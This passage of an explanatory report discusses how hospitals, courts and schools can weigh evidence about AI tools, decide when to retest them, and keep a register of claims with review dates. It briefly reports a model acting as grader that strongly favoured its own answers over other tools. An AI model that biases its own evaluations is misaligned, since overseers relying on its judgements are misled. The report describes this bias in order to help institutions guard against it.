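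Training has spread more steadily. RAND, a research organisation that surveys a national panel of districts, found that 23% had trained teachers on AI by autumn 2023 and 48% a year later. Poorer districts lag behind, as poorer hospitals do. Among districts with little poverty, 67% had offered training, compared with 39% of those with the most. In 2025, 45% of the school principals RAND surveyed said their school or district had a policy or guidance on AI. These surveys cover training and written policies, so they don't show whether anyone tests a product before buying it. There is no figure for schools comparable to the 82% for hospitals, which is itself on the high side.

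Poorer districts also lose more when guidance is missing. A wealthy suburb can pay a specialist to review a tutoring program, while a small rural district may have one person handling its computers, privacy paperwork and purchasing.

England has tried to take some of this work off schools by setting expectations for suppliers. In January 2025 the Department for Education published a list of what generative AI products for schools should do, and a year later revised it as product safety standards. The standards cover filtering of harmful content, monitoring, security, privacy and testing, including testing new versions before release. The 2026 revision added children's cognitive and emotional development and the risk that a product manipulates its users. A head teacher with no technical staff can send the list to a supplier and ask for a reply on each point, but the school still largely has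 to trust the supplier's answers.

### How fast the rules change

| Rule or guidance | First version | Change | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| US evidence rules for AI | Study began in 2023 | December 2029 at the earliest | At least six years |
| US disclosure rule for predictive models | Applied from January 2025 | ASTP proposed dropping it in December 2025 | 11 months to a proposal |
| Guidance for judges in England and Wales | December 2023 | April and October 2025 | 16 months, then 6 |
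| England's product safety standards | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
| New York City's block on ChatGPT | January 2023 | May 2023 | 4 months |

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the same month the evidence committee published Rule 707, and will retire that version of the model while the rule is still a draft. England revises its school standards every year, but even that is slower than the pace of the leading developers, who have been releasing new models every few months.

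However, a rule that changes slowly isn't necessarily out of date. *Daubert* is from 1993, but judges have had little trouble applying its questions to Copilot and ChatGPT, because how a method was tested and how often it fails are relevant to any method. Rules that name a technology have fared worse. New York's block covered only one chatbot, and much of the criticism of Rule 707 was about what "machine-generated" would include. According to LexVisio, trial lawyers pointed out that the term could cover surveillance footage and phone location data. The term "artificial intelligence" in the revised draft raises the same problem, and the Justice Department has already objected that its own definition is different.

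## Weighing the sources and deciding when to look again

A hospital that has gathered a benchmark score, a vendor's brochure, two studies and a warning from another hospital still has to decide which to believe, and for how long. Deciding which to believe is an old problem; Plato asked in the *Charmides* whether someone who isn't a doctor can tell a real doctor from a pretender.

### Choosing between experts

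Goldman's *Experts* (2001) set out the modern version, in which a layperson hears two apparent experts disagree on a subject the layperson can't judge directly. Goldman lists five things the layperson might go by: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials and ratings, their interests and biases, and their track records.

The arguments are of limited help to a novice, who can't check most of the premises, which Goldman calls *esoteric* statements. A novice can still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other ignores them, although a practised debater can give that impression without knowing much. Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because statements that are esoteric today can become checkable later. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day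 will see whether the astronomers were right.

The legal scholar Scott Brewer had been more pessimistic in a 1998 article in the *Yale Law Journal*. Brewer argued that a lay judge can't follow the substance of a scientific dispute. Checking testimony for self-contradiction catches few errors, a confident manner has no particular connection with being right, and the two sides' credentials are often about equal. A judge who picks an expert on these grounds therefore does no better than a coin toss, and the verdict lacks legitimacy even if it happens to be correct. Brewer proposed that someone with both legal authority and scientific training should decide instead. Few courts could find such a person for AI, and that person would constantly have to update their knowledge.

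Anderson (2011) replied in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* that a high school education and access to the web are enough to judge whom to trust. Citizens can look up whether the people making a claim work in the field, have misled anyone before, have a financial stake, and answer their critics. They can then check whether the trustworthy experts agree, as they do on climate change, Anderson's main example. Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement until experts reach a consensus.

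Later writers have mostly thought this too hopeful. *Second-order assessment of scientific expert claims and sharing epistemic burdens* argues that laypeople can't easily make such checks and that experts should do more of the work when they address the public. Ribeiro, in *No Need to Toss a Coin*, rejects Brewer's coin toss but finds no single criterion that settles every conflict between experts. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, examines each of Goldman's tests and argues that they help people who already trust the right sources extend that trust to new ones, but can't settle a live dispute, because both sides then have credentials and arguments and accuse each other of bias.

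Levy's objection has less force for hospitals, courts and schools than for a citizen puzzled by climate science. These institutions are novices about AI but experts in the work it does for them. A doctor may not know why a model left a drug out of a summary but can see that the drug is missing. One of Levy's own examples shows the limit of this advantage. If new brake pads work well, the driver knows that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing. Similarly, doctors can tell whether a tool's drafts are complete by reading them, but not whether the tool prevents readmissions.

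Brewer's tie between two well-qualified experts could easily arise in court over a facial recognition program. Instead of deciding which expert explains the program better, the judge can ask both sides how it performed on similar cases where the answer was known, and who chose those cases. The New York judge who tried out Copilot was doing a crude version of this.

### Track records that expire

Goldman's favourite test, the track record, works less well for AI. A doctor who diagnosed well last year is the same doctor this year. But when a model that wrote 1,000 good summaries is replaced, its successor has no track record, even if it keeps the name.

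Companies and researchers outlast the models they make claims about, so an institution can track how well their claims hold up instead of tracking each model. Epic's accuracy figure for its first sepsis model failed when the Michigan researchers checked it, and its figure for the second held up at four health systems. Two checks are a short record, but they are more relevant to Epic's next claim than the accuracy of a model it has replaced.

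Douven and Kriegeskorte, in *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust*, give some reason to think this kind of bookkeeping works. Using a large set of real people's probability judgements, they simulated communities in which each member gradually gave more weight to peers who had outperformed them. Members learned whom to defer to without anyone labelling the experts, and learned faster when they shared reputations. One hospital sees only a few checked claims a year, so it would need to pool them with others.

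Evidence about a source's interests also stays useful after a new release. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The company studies weren't necessarily wrong, since companies may mostly fund research on drugs they expect to succeed. But the gap affects how much weight a favourable result deserves. Suppose a vendor would publish a favourable study 95% of the time if its product were good and 80% of the time if it were mediocre. A hospital that thought these equally likely should raise its estimate that the product is good from 50% to only 54% after a favourable study, but lower it to 20% after an unfavourable one.

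Anderson's question about answering critics is also useful, because a reader can apply it without understanding the science. Thomson Reuters disputed the Stanford study of its research tool but never released the questions behind its own 90% figure. Epoch AI was late to disclose OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, but it has since published the errors it found in the benchmark. Skipper's *The Humility Heuristic* suggests a related test, based on the idea that people worth trusting admit what they don't know. A buyer can ask a vendor what its tool does badly. Vendors will soon learn to prepare a modest-sounding reply, so the answer is useful only if it names a weakness the buyer can look for.

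Consensus and credentials lose the most value as guides to AI. By the time specialists agree about a model, its developer has usually replaced it, and a professor who knew language models well in 2023 may be badly wrong about them now. Anderson's advice to suspend judgement is also hard for an institution to follow, since doctors will go on using chatbots while the hospital waits. A small trial with an end date is probably the nearest practical equivalent.

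### Sources that repeat each other

Several sources that agree are better evidence than one, but only if they could have disagreed. Suppose a hospital thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false, then hears it from a source that is four times as likely to make the claim if it is true as if it is false. The odds that the claim is true rise from even to 4 to 1, or 80%. An equally good second source that reached its conclusion independently multiplies the odds by four again, to 16 to 1, or 94%. If the second source merely copied the first, the probability stays at 80%.

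Goldman gives the general rule. When source A has already made a claim, the odds should change by this ratio when source B agrees:

(chance that B agrees with A if the claim is true) ÷ (chance that B agrees with A if the claim is false)

If B always copies A, it agrees 100% of the time whether A is right or wrong, so the ratio is 1. The ratio is also 1 if B repeats A only 40% of the time, equally often in both cases. Many sources fall between copying and independence. If B would agree 90% of the time when A is right and 45% of the time when A is wrong, the ratio is 2, which raises the odds that A is right from 4 to 1 to 8 to 1, or about 89%.

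Many sources on AI repeat the same evidence. A hospital might read in a newspaper, a consultant's report, a vendor's slides and a systematic review that AI drafts match doctors' summaries, when all four rely on the Groningen study. The 39 meta-analyses that found benefits from AI in education count as far fewer than 39 separate findings to the extent that they averaged the same weak studies.

A shared AI grader is harder to notice. When Feng and colleagues had AI models grade their pairs of clinical answers, the models ordered the tools after first place differently than the doctors did and reported more lopsided wins. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. Its rankings had an average correlation of −0.2 with the doctors', on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Two evaluators who both use GPT-5.5 as a grader could therefore agree because they share its bias.

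Levy points out that it takes expertise to judge whether experts are independent enough, because scientists properly rely on each other. That is true of a whole field's consensus, but simple copying is easy to trace. Hospital staff can trace each figure back to the original measurement and count the measurements instead of the documents. If two measurements used different cases, graders and funders, it is reasonable to count them as two.

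### "AI can" and "AI cannot"

*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* groups "can" and "cannot" statements together, but the "cannot" statements are easier to overturn. One success is enough to show that AI can do a task, while showing that it can't would require ruling out every model, prompt and tool, and checking again after each new release.

The claim "no AI can do this" is likely to go out of date sooner than the claim "this product can do this". A release from any developer could disprove the first claim. If there are perhaps 20 releases in a year, and each has a 5% chance of disproving it, the claim has about a 36% chance of still being true at the end of the year (0.95²⁰). Only changes to the product could make the second claim false. With three changes in the year and the same 5% risk from each, its chance of still being true is about 86% (0.95³).

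Poor elicitation makes matters worse, as GPT-6 Astra's very different scores on the same puzzle games showed. Iacono's *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* gives an example in which both the model and the test set-up changed. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of a standard set of software problems, and GPT-5, released fifteen months later, solved 74.9%. Anyone who had concluded from the first figure that AI couldn't do most such work would soon have been wrong, whether the new model or the new set-up contributed more to the gain.

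A claim that AI can do something may also stop being true. A vendor may switch to a cheaper model, and in the clinicians' red-teaming exercise, newer versions of ChatGPT mishandled some prompts that GPT-3.5 had answered acceptably. Even when the claim is true, a model that has done something once may not do it reliably.

Many ordinary rules depend on an unwritten assumption that AI cannot do something. A school may set a take-home project because chatbots do it badly, or a court may accept a voice recording because such a convincing fake used to be impossible. These rules fail without warning, so they need the earliest review dates. Some are easy to check. For example, a teacher can put the project through a current chatbot before each term. It also helps to record the model, date and settings with the result, as *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* recommends.

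### How often to test

Testing too often wastes money, and testing too rarely leaves people relying on an outdated judgement. Suppose a test costs C. Material changes, such as a new model or a different mix of patients, happen at random at a rate of λ a month, and nobody notices them until the next test. Relying on the outdated judgement costs L a month from the change until that test.

If an institution tests every T months, testing costs C/T a month. Each interval brings λT changes on average. A change typically comes halfway through, which leaves T/2 months of outdated judgement, so the expected loss is λLT²/2 per interval, or λLT/2 per month. The total monthly cost is

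C/T + λLT/2

The first part falls as T gets longer and the second part rises. The total is lowest where the two are equal, which gives

T = √(2C/(λL))

A hypothetical hospital discharges 2,000 patients a month and uses a tool to draft their summaries. In a full test, two clinicians mark each of 300 cases, which takes 180 hours in total. At $100 an hour plus $2,000 for preparation, C is $20,000. The hospital expects a material change about every eight months, so λ is 1/8. It guesses that an unnoticed change for the worse would cause one extra harmful omission per 100 patients, at an average cost of $2,000 each, so L is $40,000 a month. The best interval between tests is then √8, or about 2.8 months.

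The hospital doesn't need precise inputs. If its estimate of L is four times too high, the interval it calculates is too short by only a factor of two. Small departures from the best interval also add little to the cost. Testing every 2.8 months costs about $14,100 a month in total, and testing every two months or every four would cost $15,000, so testing every quarter is fine.

For a school district with a small AI tool, an outdated judgement might cost only $1,000 a month. If the test still costs $20,000, the formula gives an interval of about 18 months, but the district shouldn't test on its own. A test can keep its judgement right only until the next change, on average 1/λ or eight months later, so a test is worth at most L/λ, or $8,000. The formula doesn't work here because it is an approximation for short intervals, in which a second change is unlikely. Testing every 18 months would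 cost the district about $1,700 a month, compared with $1,000 a month if its judgement were always wrong.

If fifty districts with the same tool split the cost, each would pay $400, and the formula gives a test about every 2.5 months. Independent evaluators and living reviews make economic sense for the same reason, since they are in effect pooled tests. A district on its own could also run a much cheaper test. If a few teachers could check the tool for $500, the check would be worth doing about every 2.8 months, although it would miss more than a full test.

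A more exact calculation allows for the fact that a second change can't make a judgement out of date when it is out of date already. It gives somewhat longer intervals, about 3.2 months for the hospital and 2.8 for the fifty districts. The other assumptions matter more:

- The test catches every material change. If it caught only half of them, the hospital would need to test about every seven weeks.
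- The loss builds up steadily. Where the harm is a rare death, an average monthly figure hides what matters most, and a hospital could reasonably test more often.
- L includes harm to patients or pupils. A hospital that counts only its own costs will test too rarely.
- Institutions that share a test use the same version in similar ways.
- Staff act on the result at once.

*When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) deals with a similar problem for model owners, who have to decide when to retrain. It weighs the cost of retraining against the cost of mistakes and sets upper limits on how many retrainings could be worthwhile.

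The hospital can do better than a fixed schedule if it knows about some of the changes to its AI system in advance. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) examined one firm's AI system through fourteen rounds of testing. It recommends basing the schedule only on drift that the firm's change log doesn't explain, because the firm can routinely test after each known change. Uncertainty about the system still grew between tests, and after about five weeks with no test and no known change, the firm could no longer tell whether a shift as large as the one from its biggest update had happened. Fourteen rounds give only a rough estimate, and the paper doesn't calculate a best interval because it had no figures for the firm's costs.

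Suppose the invented hospital's contract makes the vendor announce half of all material changes, and the hospital tests each announced change before accepting it. Only the unannounced half now affects the schedule, so λ drops to 1/16 and the interval lengthens to four months. The total cost, including the extra tests, falls from about $14,100 a month to $11,250. A notice clause is therefore worth nearly $3,000 a month to this hospital, and its negotiators could concede roughly that much to get one.

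### A register for the discharge-summary tool

To avoid forgetting review dates, an institution can keep a *register of claims*, a table with one row for each claim about a tool. Each row lists the version the claim applies to, its source and date, the next review date, the events that would bring the review forward, and the person who has to act. A spreadsheet is enough. The example below uses the same invented hospital, with invented figures, to show how an entry changes as evidence comes in.

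In January 2027 the hospital is considering version 8 of a drafting tool. The medical director opens an entry with the claim that the tool's drafts for general medical wards omit a drug or other serious item no more often than doctors' own summaries do. The claim's status is "unconfirmed".

The vendor names the underlying model, which scores close to the maximum on tests of medical knowledge. The score doesn't change the status of the claim, which is about omissions. But it makes lack of knowledge an unlikely cause of errors, so the clinical lead, a ward doctor who looks after the tool, decides to focus the test on omissions.

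The vendor's own figures come next. It reports a serious omission in 2% of 400 drafts. The contracts manager records this as the vendor's figure, with the version and date, and asks who marked the drafts. A trade magazine and a consultant quote the same 2%, so the manager lists them under the vendor's entry, and they add nothing to the hospital's confidence.

The Groningen scores are for an older model, so they are weak evidence about version 8. The study's list of common omissions will stay useful for longer, and the clinical lead adds the course of the illness and the management plan to what markers must check. No independent evaluator has tested the product. The librarian finds no study of version 8 in the EPPI Centre's living map and makes a note to search again when the next version of the map appears.

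In March another hospital reports that version 8 omitted blood thinners from four of about 900 drafts. Without waiting for the hospital's own test, the chief pharmacist orders that every draft for patients on blood thinners be checked from the first day of use.

The hospital's silent trial finishes in April. Of 300 drafts, 18 (6%) have a serious omission, compared with 15 (5%) of the doctors' own summaries, a difference too small to show that either is better. The medical director approves the tool for general medicine only. The vendor's figure of 2% now looks wrong, because at that rate 300 drafts should contain about six serious omissions, and 18 would almost never occur by chance. Before counting this against the vendor, the contracts manager checks whether the vendor defined a serious omission in the same way and tested similar patients.

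In May the clinical lead plants 60 omissions in practice drafts about invented patients, and the doctors who check the drafts catch 40. If they did as well on the wards, about 2% of summaries would go out with a serious omission, compared with 5% of summaries that doctors write by hand with no second check. The real difference is probably smaller, because people check more carefully in an exercise. The register now looks like this.

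| Claim | Version | Source and date | Look again | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing, 6% of general medical drafts lack a serious item, against 5% of doctors' own summaries | 8 | Own silent trial, 300 discharges, April 2027 | July 2027, or on notice of any change | Medical director decides where staff may use the tool |
| Doctors catch about two thirds of such omissions | 8, and probably later versions | Own exercise, 60 planted omissions, May 2027 | May 2028, or if doctors start editing much less | Clinical lead retrains staff |
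| The tool cannot reliably carry over blood thinners | 8 | Another hospital's report, March 2027, confirmed in own trial | At every model change, and by July 2027 | Chief pharmacist keeps or lifts the extra check |
| Drafts save three minutes each at most | A different tool, at Stanford | Stanford's system logs, 2026 | Before the contract renewal | Finance director has staff measure the time in the hospital's own logs |

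The claim about how well doctors check has a later review date than the others because it is about people. The Stanford figure is a placeholder until the hospital has measured its own.

In June the vendor announces version 9, which uses a new model, and this triggers a review of every row. To save time, the hospital starts with what *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* calls a sentinel bridge, a small set of cases chosen because they are the most likely to change the conclusion. The clinical lead picks 40 drafts with long stays, changed doses or blood thinners, and runs both versions on them. If version 9 leaves out a drug that version 8 included, the medical director can refuse the update at once. If version 9 does well, the hospital runs the full 300 cases before switching. The April result stays in the register, labelled as a version 8 result, so that anyone can later see what the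 hospital knew and when.

The hospital also needs a rule for missed dates, or staff will let them slip, as has happened with many living reviews. A sensible rule is that an overdue entry goes back to "unconfirmed" and the stricter practice applies until somebody runs the test. Here a pharmacist would have to check every draft, and that extra work would prompt staff to run the test soon.

### Shorter entries for a court and a school

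The same columns suit other institutions. These entries are invented as well, except for the results from Tennessee and the warnings about fake recordings.

| Claim | Version | Source and date | Look again | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Court:** the clerks' research tool cited real, current and relevant cases in 91 of 100 test questions | January 2027 release | Law librarian's test, January 2027 | April 2027, on notice of a change, or when a new ruling alters a tested answer | Chief clerk sets the checking rule |
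| **Court:** nobody can reliably tell a good fake recording from a real one | Any | OpenAI's and Meta's warnings, October 2026 | Whenever a party disputes a recording | The judge asks both sides for evidence |
| **School:** sixth-graders using Coursemojo scored about 8 points higher on Tennessee's reading test | The version in those 12 schools | Stanford's living review, November 2026 | Spring 2027, when the next full review is due | Assistant superintendent, before renewal |
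| **School:** the mathematics tutor gives hints without giving away the answer | January 2027 release | Teachers acting as pupils, 50 conversations, January 2027 | Each term | Lead teacher |
| **School:** a chatbot cannot do the history project to a passing standard | Any chatbot that pupils can use | A teacher's attempt, January 2027 | Before each term | Head of history changes the project |

A court should mostly limit its register to the tools its own staff use. Judges generally can't investigate the facts of a pending case in private, so a court can't use the register to decide in advance whether a party's AI evidence is reliable. The register can include questions for the judge to ask. The entry on fake recordings is due for review when somebody disputes a recording, rather than on a set date, because the claim matters only then.

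A district can't repeat the 2,045-pupil study in the Coursemojo row, so it uses that study's result, notes that nobody assigned the schools at random, and waits for the review team's next version. It needs no outside help with the history project.

A small district could also copy rows from a neighbouring district that uses the same product. Each copied row should name the neighbour's test as its source. Otherwise, if ten districts compare registers and find that they agree about the tutor, they may mistake one teacher's 50 conversations for ten separate tests.
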